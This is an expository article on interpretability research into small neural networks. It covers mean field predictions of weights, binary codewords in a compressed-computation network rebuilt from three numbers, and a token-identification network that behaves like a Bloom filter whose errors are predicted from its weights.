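Rubin and colleagues used these equations to predict the weights of a network with 150 inputs and 700 neurons. The network's target function depended on a single direction in the input space, through a linear term and a smaller cubic term. The theory reduced each neuron's 150 incoming weights to one important number, their overlap with that direction.

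At high T, the predicted overlaps form a single Gaussian around zero. When T falls to about 0.18, some neurons move to new clusters near 1 and −1, while the others remain around zero. The network begins to learn the cubic term at this point. The group trained ensembles of 200 networks and measured how often each overlap occurred. As they increased network size and the amount of data together, the measurements approached the predicted curve. The remaining differences were largest near the transition.

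They also applied the method to modular addition, the task on which researchers had found a small network using a Fourier transform. The equations reduced to a single unknown, and the predicted weights were waves like those seen in earlier experiments. Here the theory yields the network's algorithm instead of just describing one that someone has already found.

The sparse denoiser's weights form similar clusters around zero and two other values. Its training has reached a minimum, so the spread within the clusters comes from the fixed pattern of connections rather than from training noise, which keeps the weights fluctuating in the networks of Rubin and colleagues.

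### Applying the theory when neurons are scarce

The clover experiment supports mean field theory for a network with many more neurons than inputs. The denoiser has three times as many features as neurons, so the theory has to be extended. Feature i on its own passes through a network with one input, one output and 1,024 neurons, where each neuron contributes one encoder weight and one decoder weight. This pair of weights is the part that responds to the background. Vaintrob treats the full denoiser as many of these small theories affecting one another through interference, and acknowledges that this requires heavily modifying the usual mean field.

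In a later post, *Generalization and infinite width*, Vaintrob suggests why the approach might still work. All the features share a limited supply of weights, and regularization penalizes the total size of those weights. This pushes each feature's small network toward smaller weights than if it were trained alone. Very wide networks follow mean field theory when regularization is strong. With weaker regularization, the hidden weights of an infinitely wide network stay in their random starting distribution, and only the last layer learns.

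The approach can fail if a task depends on one neuron or a few, because removing a neuron then changes the background substantially. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) includes such specialization among the patterns a layer may learn, alongside patterns in which the neurons keep a Gaussian distribution. The denoiser without superposition is close to the specialized case, since each of its neurons handles at most one feature. With superposition, mean field theory is more plausible if each feature uses many neurons. At 32 neurons per feature, random variation would still be noticeable, with a standard deviation of about 5.6 neurons.

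Vaintrob says the theory agrees well with experiments on the weights' coarse structure and predicts the different scales of the encoder and decoder weights. These claims are stronger than the qualitative account of frustration, but readers cannot check them without the derivation. Vaintrob planned to publish a more formal paper in 2026. The later post said the complete theory of sparse denoising was not yet published, and predicted that it would combine mean field effects with those of the weakly regularized limit. In a September 3 talk, *Statistical theory of learning sparse structure*, Vaintrob (2026) presented mean field work on toy models trained on sparse data and reported similar structure in language models.

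*Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks*, a formal paper on a related subject that appeared in July 2026, compares infinitely wide networks with networks whose width grows only polynomially with input size. It proves that, for a fixed depth, the two can learn the same targets from a polynomial number of examples. This makes it less likely that mechanisms found in the infinite-width equations are artifacts of assuming unlimited neurons, but the paper does not predict the weights of a denoiser with more features than neurons.

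### What the theory does not yet explain

The scatter only partly matches the prediction. The central cluster looks roughly Gaussian, but the two outer clusters do not, and they seem to contain further structure, perhaps two kinds of points. Vaintrob suspects that the random pattern leaves out a subtle regularity and that the network is too small for the large-network approximation to work well. Training larger networks with the same ratio n/m could help distinguish these explanations, since an effect of small size should fade as the network grows.

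The results are more complicated with a more conventional activation function and loss. Vaintrob also trained a denoiser with softmax cross-entropy and GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models. GeLU only roughly halves small inputs, so small amounts of noise and interference are much harder to suppress than with tanh cubed. For an input of 0.1, GeLU outputs 0.054, more than fifty times the output of tanh cubed.

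The weights in this network still formed clusters, and Vaintrob reports that the frustrated sign pattern remained. But pairs of weights in one small cluster were now correlated with pairs in a larger, more diffuse one, so the theory has to treat two pairs, or four weights, as a single unit. This version still doesn't explain some finer layers within the clusters.

The random pattern also describes the weights poorly when there are only slightly more features than neurons. With n = 768 and m = 512, again using GeLU and softmax cross-entropy, the weights showed an elaborate regular structure that Vaintrob could not model. Fewer features have to share neurons at this ratio, which may reduce frustration and allow training to find orderly ways of sharing them. Vaintrob has also tried mixing different types of features, but has not found a version that gives clean results in both theory and experiment.

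## Reading a binary code from the weights and testing it

Vaintrob describes the sparse denoiser's pattern of connections only statistically. In July 2026, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim described a smaller network more specifically. They read from the weights which neurons each feature uses, tested this reading by moving activity between neurons, and rebuilt the network from a list of connections and three numbers.

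This is the compressed-computation network without its residual connection. Its 50 neurons produce the output y = W_out ReLU(W_in x), and the target for each of the 100 features is ReLU(xᵢ), which is zero when the feature is negative. With p = 0.02 and amplitudes between −1 and 1, an input has on average one positive feature and one negative feature.

### Changing the exponent of the loss

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained the network to minimize the average of |yᵢ − ReLU(xᵢ)|ʳ for several values of r. With r = 2, the usual squared error, training produced the naive solution. With r = 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, it produced a solution that treats all the features nearly alike.

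With exponent r = 2, half of the features have errors near zero and half have errors near 1/3, which is the mean squared error of returning zero when the feature is positive. With every higher exponent, the errors of all 100 features lie in a narrow band far below 1/3. Their coefficient of variation is between 0.028 and 0.046, and it changes by at most 0.003 between random seeds.

Under fourth-power loss, the naive solution has 28 times the loss of the trained network. A random network has 56 times the loss of the trained network, about the same as returning zero for every feature. Because the loss raises errors to the fourth power, 28 times the loss corresponds to errors about 2.3 times larger. The trained network's advantage must come from sharing neurons, because the target no longer contains a mixing term that the network could use.

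The advantage depends on how errors are measured. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* retrained the same network with p = 0.01, using five seeds for each loss. The mean squared error was 0.00119 after training with fourth-power loss and 0.00083 after training with squared error. The first network, which shares neurons, has 43% more squared error than the second, which ignores half the features. Sharing neurons replaces a few complete misses with many small errors, which lowers the loss only when the exponent is higher than two.

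### Two groups of encoder weights

The encoder has 5,000 weights, one for each feature and neuron pair. A histogram of these weights has two separate peaks. Most are slightly negative, with a mean of −0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.01. The rest, about one in nine, are much larger and positive, with a mean of 0.34 and a standard deviation of 0.06.

The gap between the peaks makes it easy to turn the weights into a binary code. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim counted every weight above 0.05 as "on". A feature's codeword is the set of neurons to which it has "on" weights. When the feature is active alone at a positive amplitude, it switches these neurons on, and all the others receive a negative input, which their ReLUs set to zero.

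Each codeword contains 5 to 7 neurons, with an average of 5.5. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords, with an average of 10.9. The trained code is therefore close to biregular, meaning that every codeword contains the same number of neurons and every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. In the naive solution, 50 features would each have a codeword of one neuron, and the other 50 would have no codeword.

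The codewords overlap only a little. With about 11 features on each neuron, two features share 0.55 neurons on average.

### Moving activity between codewords

A histogram shows where the large weights are, but not whether the decoder uses their positions to identify features. The sizes of the activations might also matter, since the weights within a codeword are not all equal.

To test this, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim activated feature i, recorded the activations of the neurons in its codeword, and moved those values to the neurons in feature j's codeword. If the neurons' positions identify the feature, the decoder's largest output should now be for feature j. This happened for every pair of features with codewords of equal length.

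The swap would have failed if the decoder depended on a precise pattern of sizes within each codeword. But the test activated only one feature at a time, so it did not show whether the decoder can separate two overlapping codewords active together. It also checked only which output was largest, not whether that output had the correct amplitude.

### A decoder that approximately inverts the encoder

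The trained decoder closely resembles a multiple of the encoder's pseudoinverse, the matrix that comes nearest to undoing the encoder. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim wrote each matrix as a list of 5,000 numbers and calculated the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It was 0.996, and a cosine of 1 would mean that the matrices were identical apart from their overall scale. When the pseudoinverse is scaled to fit the decoder as closely as possible, the remaining difference is about 9% of the decoder's norm.

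A high cosine does not guarantee that the difference is harmless, so they also replaced the trained decoder with a scaled pseudoinverse. The fourth-power loss rose by a factor of only 1.15, compared with 28 for the naive solution.

Because the codewords overlap little, the pseudoinverse is close to a multiple of the encoder's transpose. The network therefore estimates each feature mainly from the neurons in its codeword. The pseudoinverse also gives negative weights to some neurons outside the codeword, so their activity lowers the feature's estimate.

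### Six features on four neurons

A network with n = 6 and m = 4 is small enough to work out by hand. Four neurons form six different pairs, so each feature can have its own pair as a codeword. Let feature 12 use neurons 1 and 2, feature 13 use neurons 1 and 3, and so on. The encoder's weights are 1 within a codeword and 0 outside it:

| | 12 | 13 | 14 | 23 | 24 | 34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
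| Neuron 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Neuron 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The pseudoinverse of this matrix W is W⁺ = Wᵀ(WWᵀ)⁻¹. WWᵀ has 3s on its diagonal, because each neuron is in the codewords of three features, and 1s everywhere else, because each pair of neurons is the codeword of one feature. To estimate a feature, the resulting decoder gives weight 1/3 to each of the two neurons in its codeword and −1/6 to each of the other two.

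Suppose feature 12 is active alone at a positive amplitude a. The hidden values are (a, a, 0, 0), and the outputs are:

| Feature | Calculation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | a/3 + a/3 | 2a/3 |
| 13, 14, 23, 24 | a/3 − a/6 | a/6 |
| 34 | −a/6 − a/6 | −a/3 |

The largest output is for the right feature, but it is a third too small. The four features that share a neuron with feature 12 wrongly get positive outputs. Feature 34, which shares none, gets a negative output, which remains because there is no ReLU at the output.

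The total squared error is (1/3)² + 4(1/6)² + (1/3)² = 1/3, in units of a². The naive solution handles four features perfectly and misses two, so its error is a² for one feature in three. Its average is also 1/3. With one feature active, squared error gives no reason to prefer either solution, but any higher exponent favors sharing:

| Exponent r | Shared neurons | Naive solution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
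| 2.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.33 |

This fits the experiments, in which every exponent above 2 led to sharing.

Inputs with two active features break the tie at r = 2. Suppose feature 12 is at a and feature 13 is at −a. They cancel on neuron 1, leaving hidden values of (0, a, 0, 0), so features 12, 23 and 24 all have an output of a/3. The squared error is 0.75a². In the naive solution, a negative feature can affect only its own neuron, so it does no harm.

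When two features are both positive, sharing has a slightly lower average squared error than the naive solution, 0.53a² against 0.67a². But averaged over all pairs and signs at this amplitude, the error is 0.47a² for sharing and 0.33a² for the naive solution. The calculation covers only this encoder and decoder, but it agrees with the outcome of training on squared error.

### Why the outputs are too small

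The 2/3 in the example is m/n. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* proves that, for any code, an unscaled pseudoinverse returns this share of an active feature's amplitude on average. The result holds when the ReLUs change nothing, so that the network reduces to the matrix P = W⁺W, which projects the features onto an m-dimensional subspace. The entry Pᵢᵢ is the share of feature i's amplitude that reaches its own output. For any such projection these shares add up to m, so their average over the n features is m/n.

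With 100 features and 50 neurons, the average share is therefore ½. Training affects only how evenly the features divide the total. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* measured shares between 0.48 and 0.52 in networks trained with fourth-power loss. Under squared error, they ranged from 0.009 to 0.994, as expected when some features have a neuron to themselves and others are ignored.

Multiplying the decoder by a scale s raises the output for the active feature, but it also enlarges the false readings. In the six-feature example, the fourth-power error for a lone feature at amplitude 1 is

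(1 − 2s/3)⁴ + 4(s/6)⁴ + (s/3)⁴

The error is smallest at s = 1.05, where the output is 0.70. Restoring the full amplitude requires s = 1.5, which enlarges the false readings to ¼ and −½ and nearly triples the error.

The same calculation gives a rough prediction for the trained network. The squares of the entries in row i of P add up to Pᵢᵢ. If Pᵢᵢ is ½, the active feature's own output contributes ¼ to that sum, and the other 99 outputs contribute the remaining ¼. If they contribute equally, each gives a false reading of about 0.05. The fourth-power error is then smallest at s = 1.64, where the active feature's output is 0.82 of its true amplitude and each false reading is about 0.08.

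Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured the actual response by activating one feature at a time. The output was close to a ReLU with a slope of 0.81 and was almost identical for all 100 features. They give the same explanation for the low slope, that reducing every active output also reduces interference at the many inactive outputs.

The rough calculation also accounts for the higher squared error of these networks. It predicts an error 71% as large as that from returning zero everywhere, which is p/6, or 0.00167. Nearly all of the predicted error comes from the 99 small false readings. The error measured in the retrained networks, 0.00119, is also 71% of that baseline. The calculation ignores the off-code weights and inputs with several active features, so the close agreement may be partly luck.

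### Two active features and the off-code weights

The six-feature encoder has zeros outside the codewords, whereas the trained encoder has small negative weights there. These weights don't change the hidden values when a single positive feature is active, because the ReLU outputs zero for both negative and zero inputs. They do affect the hidden values when two features are active. The next table compares the hidden values of the six-feature network with off-code weights of 0 and −0.1.

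| Feature 12 | Feature 13 | Hidden values, off-code 0 | Hidden values, off-code −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2, 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0.9, 0.9, 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1.1, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.05, 1, 0.05, 0 | 1.05, 0.995, 0, 0 |
| −1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0.1, 0.1 |

When feature 12 is active alone at amplitude 1, the values on its two neurons add up to 2. A second positive feature on neuron 1 raises the total to 3, and the off-code weight reduces it to 2.9. If the second feature is negative instead, the total falls to 1, and the off-code weight raises it to 1.1. In both cases, the weight removes a tenth of the interference.

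Negative off-code weights also act as a threshold. When feature 12 is strong and feature 13 is very weak, feature 12's negative weight on neuron 3 switches off that neuron, which only feature 13 was driving. In a network with biases, a negative bias could do this, but here the threshold rises and falls with the activity of the other features.

The last row of the table shows the disadvantage. A lone negative feature should leave every neuron off, but it now weakly activates the neurons outside its codeword. With the original decoder, feature 34 would get a false reading of about 0.07. Larger off-code weights would make this worse, which may be one reason the trained ones are so small.

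The correction is larger in the trained network because its codewords are longer. Another positive feature that shares one neuron with a codeword adds 0.34 to that neuron's input per unit of amplitude. It also subtracts 0.02 from each of the codeword's other four or five neurons, which offsets about a quarter of the increase in the codeword's total input. A positive feature that shares no neurons with the codeword subtracts about 0.11 from that total per unit of amplitude. Averaged over all pairs of features, the off-code weights cancel about half of the interference with a codeword's total input.

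Off-code weights cannot fix every collision. If features 12 and 34 are both active at amplitude a, all four neurons have the same value. Features 13 and 24 would produce the same hidden state, as would 14 and 23, so no decoder can tell which pair is active. The pseudoinverse outputs a/3 for all six features. Such ambiguities are much easier to avoid with 50 neurons and codewords of about five neurons, because two active features use only about a fifth of the layer.

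### Replacing the weights with three numbers

If this account is right, most of the variation among the trained weights should be unnecessary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested it by writing the codewords as a matrix C, with 1 for each connection in a codeword and 0 elsewhere, and building a new network:

W_in = αC + β(1 − C)

W_out = s·W_in⁺

The number α is the weight inside codewords, β the weight outside them, and s the scale of the decoder. Given C, these three numbers determine all 10,000 weights. With their best values, the resulting network's fourth-power loss was 1.13 times the trained network's, which corresponds to errors about 3% larger.

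This is stronger evidence than the histogram or the swap, because the rebuilt network has to handle the full range of inputs, including negative features and overlapping codewords. But C still comes from the trained network and specifies about 545 connections. To test whether those particular connections matter, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced C with codes they generated themselves.

Some of these codes were biregular and others were random apart from a fixed codeword length. For each kind, they also made a version with less overlap between codewords. Their procedure picks two connections, from feature i to neuron a and from feature j to neuron b, and replaces them with connections from i to b and from j to a unless this would increase the sum of squared overlaps between codewords. After 800,000 attempted swaps, the overlaps are more even, and every feature and neuron still has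 as many connections as before.

| Code, with five neurons per feature | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| Random | 1.90 |
| Biregular | 1.67 |
| Random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Biregular, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| Trained network's own code | 1.13 |

Even the worst of these codes has a far lower loss than the naive solution, so most of the benefit comes from giving each feature a short codeword. Much of the rest comes from balancing the load on the neurons and avoiding large overlaps. The best designed code does slightly better than the trained code when both have only three numbers, so the trained network's specific connections seem to contribute little. Similarly, in the ReLU autoencoder, weights built from a Hadamard matrix matched the trained network's loss without resembling its weights.

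Five neurons per feature worked best among the codeword lengths that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried. This may be because five is the longest length at which there are enough pairs of neurons for every codeword to use different ones. A five-neuron codeword contains 10 pairs, so 100 codewords contain 1,000, fewer than the 1,225 pairs among 50 neurons. If no pair is reused, no two features share more than one neuron. With six neurons per codeword, the total rises to 1,500, so some features must share at least two neurons. This causes large errors, which fourth-power loss penalizes heavily.

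Shorter codewords reduce overlap further, but each neuron then carries more of the feature's signal. When two features share one neuron, half of each codeword is affected if codewords have two neurons, as in the six-feature example, but only a fifth is affected if they have five.

### Other sizes and other training runs

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim repeated the analysis with the original model's random 1,000-dimensional embedding, but still without its residual connection. The network learned the same kind of code, with 5 to 7 neurons per feature and the same average weights inside and outside the codewords. The swap succeeded for 99.9% of pairs, and the three-number version again had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. The result does not depend on giving each feature its own input coordinate.

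At other sizes, they measured the errors but did not extract codewords. Compressing the 100 features into a 50-dimensional embedding raised the coefficient of variation of the errors from 0.03 to 0.20, so the network still spread the error over all features, but less evenly. With 1,000 features, 500 neurons and a 500-dimensional embedding, the coefficient was 0.06. These nearly equal errors are the only evidence that the larger network uses the same algorithm.

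*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* extended the comparison of losses to 400 neurons and 800 features, without the embedding. At every width, fourth-power loss gave all features nearly equal shares under the pseudoinverse, and squared error gave very unequal ones. But equal shares alone are weak evidence of a learned code, because an untrained random encoder also comes close to equal shares. With 50 neurons, the random encoder's shares ranged from 0.39 to 0.63.

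A stricter measure distinguishes trained encoders from random ones. It is the largest number of on/off features that can be active at once with every feature still reliably detectable, whichever features are active. Detection here means applying a threshold to a linear readout of the neurons' inputs before the ReLU. With 50 neurons, the limit is typically four for the trained encoder and three for a random one. With 400 neurons, it is about ten for the trained encoder and eight for a random one. The limit depends only on the encoder, so training just the decoder on top of a fixed random encoder cannot raise it.

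These gains are modest, which is consistent with the designed codes performing well. The trained encoder's relative advantage also shrinks as the network grows, from 42% at 50 neurons to 18% at 400. But all the networks trained for the same number of steps, so the larger ones may have needed more training.

Shi and colleagues accept the codewords as a well-supported mechanism for this network but caution against general conclusions about the loss. The ReLU autoencoder shares dimensions under squared error, so the effect of the loss exponent depends on the task and the architecture. The compressed-computation network has only one hidden layer, so it offers no evidence that later layers could use its slightly inaccurate outputs without the errors building up. Its sparse code resembles those in earlier theoretical constructions, but their guarantees do not carry over because they were designed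 for logical functions of on/off features, and this network was trained on continuous amplitudes.

### What the three numbers leave out

The three-number network has a loss 13% above the trained network's, even though it uses the same codewords. The difference must come from the exact weights inside and outside the codewords and from the decoder. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried restoring parts of this detail separately:

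| Encoder | Decoder | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Trained codewords, two values | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, all weights free | Scaled pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained codewords, two values | Trained freely | 1.06 |
| Original trained encoder | Scaled pseudoinverse, substituted after training | 1.15 |
| Trained together with its decoder | Scaled pseudoinverse throughout training | 1.05 |
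| Original trained encoder | Original trained decoder | 1.00 |

Freeing either matrix closes more than half of the gap. The two improvements overlap because each matrix can partly compensate for the other's limits. The original encoder's weights had adapted to a different decoder, which is why it does worse with a substituted pseudoinverse than the much simpler two-value encoder does. Restricting the decoder to the pseudoinverse raises the loss by only 5% when the encoder is trained with it.

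Neurons that belong to more codewords tend to have smaller encoder weights inside those codewords. The correlation is −0.82, and the number of codewords a neuron belongs to accounts for about 67% of the variance in the weights. A plausible explanation is that smaller weights limit the interference these neurons cause.

But balancing the load cannot be the whole explanation, because the weights also vary in a designed biregular code, where every neuron belongs to the same number of codewords. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim let all the encoder weights vary in such a network, the weights inside the codewords had a coefficient of variation of 0.15, compared with 0.17 in the trained network. Making these weights equal raises the loss, so the variation helps, but the reason is unknown. Each weight may be tuned to the particular features that share its neuron, as Vaintrob proposed for the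 sparse denoiser. Comparing the fitted weights with the overlaps around each connection would test this.

The decoder's small deviation from the pseudoinverse is also unexplained. Some deviation is to be expected, because the pseudoinverse is the best linear inverse of the encoder under squared error, while the network minimizes fourth-power error and its decoder receives values that have already passed through the ReLUs. But neither difference predicts the form the deviation takes. Nearly the same questions remain open for Gibson's network, which learned binary codes for identifying active items.

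## Checking a proposed algorithm by the errors it predicts

Unlike the network in the previous section, which has to output the strength of each positive feature, Gibson's network has to identify which features are active, regardless of their strengths. *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* proposes that it does this with an approximate Bloom filter, a data structure whose only errors are false positives. Anyone who can read the codewords from the weights can therefore predict which inputs the network will get wrong and what wrong answer it will give.

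### Equal probability for every active token

The features in this task are tokens, which are words and word fragments. A language model ends with a linear map from a vector of m numbers to n scores, called logits, one for each token in its vocabulary. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If n is much larger than m, the model cannot produce some probability distributions, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves bounds showing that even a random output matrix can give accurate probabilities for the few most likely tokens.

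Their proof constructs a suitable vector by inverting a matrix that depends on the set of tokens. Gibson thought a trained network was unlikely to do this, and designed a small task to find out what such a network does instead.

Each input contains k different tokens, drawn at random from the vocabulary. Every token has its own vector, and the input is the sum of the k tokens' vectors, each multiplied by a random positive amplitude. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons with a residual connection around it, and a final matrix maps the result to n logits. The correct output assigns probability 1/k to each token present and zero to all others.

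The amplitudes vary because Gibson wanted to imitate one part of a larger model. One mechanism in such a model could select the likely tokens and give them equal logits, and another could make small adjustments to produce the right unequal probabilities. When Gibson trained a network to produce unequal probabilities, it learned the same kind of hidden layer.

Training used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, and drew a new random set of tokens for every example. The loss was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for this target is the average of ln((1/k)/qᵢ) over the k tokens present, where qᵢ is the probability that the network gives to token i. This loss penalizes omissions much more than additions. If five tokens are present and the network adds a sixth, giving all six equal probability, the loss is ln(6/5), or 0.18. If it instead gives one of the five a probability of only 0.001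 and divides the rest equally among the other four, the loss is 0.88.

On new token sets, the trained network put nearly all the probability on the right tokens and divided it almost equally.

### What a Bloom filter does

A Bloom filter stores a set of items in a row of m positions, each on or off. All positions are initially off. A fixed rule assigns each possible item d positions, scattered as if at random. These positions are the item's codeword, which Gibson calls its hash. Adding an item switches on every position in its codeword, and any that are already on stay on.

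A program checks whether an item is in the set by looking at the positions in the item's codeword. If any of them is off, the item is certainly absent, because adding it would have switched that position on. If all of them are on, the item is probably present, but a combination of other items may have switched them on instead. A Bloom filter can therefore give false positives but never false negatives.

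This suits a loss that penalizes omissions heavily. It also suits a network that must ignore amplitudes, since the filter records only whether a position is on.

### Building the filter from ReLUs

Gibson first worked out how to set a network's weights by hand so that it acts as a Bloom filter. Each token gets a random codeword, and the token's vector has a 1 at every position in the codeword and 0 elsewhere. The construction assumes that amplitudes have a lower limit above zero.

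Suppose a filter has eight positions and a lower limit of 0.5. Token A has the codeword {1, 2, 5} and an amplitude of 0.9, and token B has the codeword {2, 4, 7} and an amplitude of 0.6. Position 2 belongs to both codewords, so its value is 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Hidden neuron | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
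| Input minus hidden neuron | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Each position has one hidden neuron with a bias of −0.5, so it outputs the amount by which the input at that position exceeds 0.5. The hidden layer subtracts this excess from the input through the residual connection. Every position in either codeword ends up at exactly 0.5, and every other position stays at 0. This removes the amplitudes and leaves only the union of the two codewords, {1, 2, 4, 5, 7}.

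The output matrix then adds up the values at each token's codeword. Suppose its weights are large enough for each position in the union to contribute 4 to the logit:

| Token | Codeword | Positions in the union | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (present) | 1, 2, 5 | 3 | 12 | 0.33 |
| B (present) | 2, 4, 7 | 3 | 12 | 0.33 |
| C (absent) | 1, 4, 7 | 3 | 12 | 0.33 |
| D (absent) | 1, 4, 6 | 2 | 8 | 0.006 |
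| E (absent) | 3, 6, 8 | 0 | 0 | below 0.00001 |

Tokens A and B always tie for the highest logit, because the union contains their whole codewords. Token C is a false positive. Its three positions are on because of A and B, so it gets the same probability as they do. Token D is a near miss. One of its positions is off, which divides its probability by e⁴, or about 55. Larger output weights would make near misses even less likely, but token C would still tie with A and B.

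If these five are the only tokens, the original input contained enough information to rule out C. Only A uses position 5, so A's amplitude must be 0.9. That accounts for all of position 1 and leaves nothing for C. The hidden layer discards this evidence when it reduces every position to 0.5. A decoder that used the amplitudes could avoid the mistake but would need a more complicated calculation.

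### How often the filter fails

Consider a filter with m = 100 positions, codewords of d = 10 positions, and k = 5 tokens present. One token leaves a given position off with probability 0.9, so all five leave it off with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The union therefore covers about 41% of the positions. An absent token is a false positive if all ten of its positions lie in the union, which has a probability of roughly

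(1 − (1 − d/m)ᵏ)ᵈ = 0.41¹⁰ ≈ 0.00013

With a vocabulary of 1,000, 995 tokens are absent, so the expected number of false positives is 0.13 per input, and about one input in eight has at least one. These figures are too high because they come from treating the ten positions as independent. An exact count, which allows for the positions in a codeword all being different, gives a false-positive probability of 0.000075 per absent token and at least one false positive in about one input in fourteen.

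The failure rate rises quickly with the number of tokens. The next table uses the simpler formula:

| Tokens present | Share of positions on | Chance per absent token | False positives among 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 0.000002 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.00013 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.0015 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.014 | 14 |

The filter has no fixed capacity beyond which it stops working. Gibson found that the trained network could also handle a different number of tokens than the number used in training, and described k as a soft limit.

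With longer codewords, more positions must be on by chance for an absent token to appear present, but each token that is present also switches on more positions. *The Anxiety of Influence* (2026), a paper on attention heads that may act as Bloom filters, gives the standard result that the best length is (m/k)·ln 2, at which about half the positions are on. In the example, this is 14 positions, although the failure rate hardly changes between 10 and 14.

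For a given input, the filter is most reliable when the codewords of the tokens present overlap. Five codewords with no positions in common switch on 50 positions, and each absent token then has about a 0.001 chance of being a false positive. If they overlap and switch on only 30, the chance falls to about 0.000006. Overlap between active codewords causes errors in the network that keeps amplitudes, but it is harmless here because the hidden layer removes the extra activity. Heavy overlap across the whole vocabulary would still be a poor choice, because the union of the active codewords would then cover absent tokens more often.

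### Codewords in the trained weights

The trained network has no labelled positions, so Gibson looked for codewords in its weights. Combining the token vectors with the hidden layer's input weights gives one number for each token-neuron pair. These numbers fall into two distinct groups, and the larger, positive ones form an apparently random pattern. A token's codeword is the set of neurons for which its number is in the positive group.

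Combining the hidden layer's output weights with the final matrix gives each neuron's effect on each token's logit. These effects also form two groups, and the negative ones occur for exactly the same token-neuron pairs as the positive values on the input side. The hand construction explains the change of sign, because each of its neurons measures the excess at its position, and subtracting that excess lowers the logit of every token that uses the position.

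Gibson then checked whether the hidden layer produces a union. The input weights convert the vector on the residual connection into one number per neuron, and Gibson compared these numbers before and after the hidden layer acted. Before, the values for neurons in the union varied widely, with clusters that seemed to reflect how many active codewords included each neuron. Afterwards, they lay in a fairly narrow band. In every input Gibson examined, the values before the hidden layer also separated the neurons inside the union from those outside it.

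So the network seems to carry out each step of the construction, but less exactly. Its positive weights vary in size, whereas the hand-built ones are all equal, and the values in the union are only approximately equal.

### Codewords that explain the mistakes

If the network is a Bloom filter, a single false positive should leave k + 1 tokens with equal probability. The total probability on the k correct tokens should then drop from nearly 1 to about k/(k + 1), which is 0.83 when k = 5. Few totals should fall between these two values, because an absent token's codeword either lies entirely inside the union of the correct tokens' codewords or has at least one position outside it.

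Gibson tested the network on many random token sets and plotted the probability it gave to the correct tokens. The values formed two distinct clusters, with nearly all the sets in the upper one and a small number in the lower one.

Gibson then picked one of the failures at random. The network had divided most of the probability about equally among the correct tokens and one extra token, token 1338. Together, the correct tokens' codewords covered the whole codeword of token 1338. Without the labels, a reader of the output could not have told which token was wrong.

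Several other absent tokens had small but noticeable probabilities on the same input. At least two of them were near misses, meaning that the union covered all but one position of the token's codeword. These had similar probabilities, as did near misses on other inputs. The construction predicts this, because each missing position should lower the logit by about the same amount. It also explains why the near misses appeared together with a false positive, since both become more likely when the union is unusually large.

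The match held beyond these examples. In Gibson's search through random token sets, every absent token with a high probability had a fully covered codeword.

### What the errors can and cannot establish

Many different algorithms could give the right answer on most inputs, so high accuracy alone is weak evidence of which one a network uses. The algorithms are more likely to differ in the errors they make. In another post, Gibson argued that a model with 99% accuracy may have learned an algorithm that relies on a property true of only 99% of the data. For a Bloom filter, the property is that the bits set by the tokens present don't include all the bits of any absent token. A network using such an algorithm would make its rare mistakes through the same calculation that produces its correct answers.

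A linear readout of random directions would also give its highest false readings to tokens that overlap strongly with the ones present, so overlap alone does not favour the Bloom filter. But the interference in such a readout would depend on the amplitudes, and the false readings would vary continuously. Equal shares for the false positive and similar probabilities for near misses are therefore harder to explain without a hidden layer that levels the active positions.

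Gibson's search also tested the prediction in only one direction. It showed that tokens with high false probabilities have covered codewords, but not that every absent token with a covered codeword gets a full share of the probability. If some such tokens did not, the network would have to be using information that a Bloom filter discards.

A further test would compare the network's failure rate with the rate the algorithm predicts. The learned codewords are known, so a researcher could estimate the predicted rate by drawing random token sets and counting how often the union of a set's codewords covers the codeword of an absent token. This would be stricter than using the formula for random codewords, because training may have arranged the codewords to reduce harmful overlaps. Gibson counted the failures but did not make this comparison.

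Agreement with a predicted error rate can also be misleading. *The Anxiety of Influence* reclassified one attention head after further controls, although its errors fitted the Bloom filter curve. A smooth curve that rises as more items are added is easy to match. Predicting the specific false token on a given input is much harder to do by accident, especially when the codewords are taken from the weights instead of fitted to the errors.

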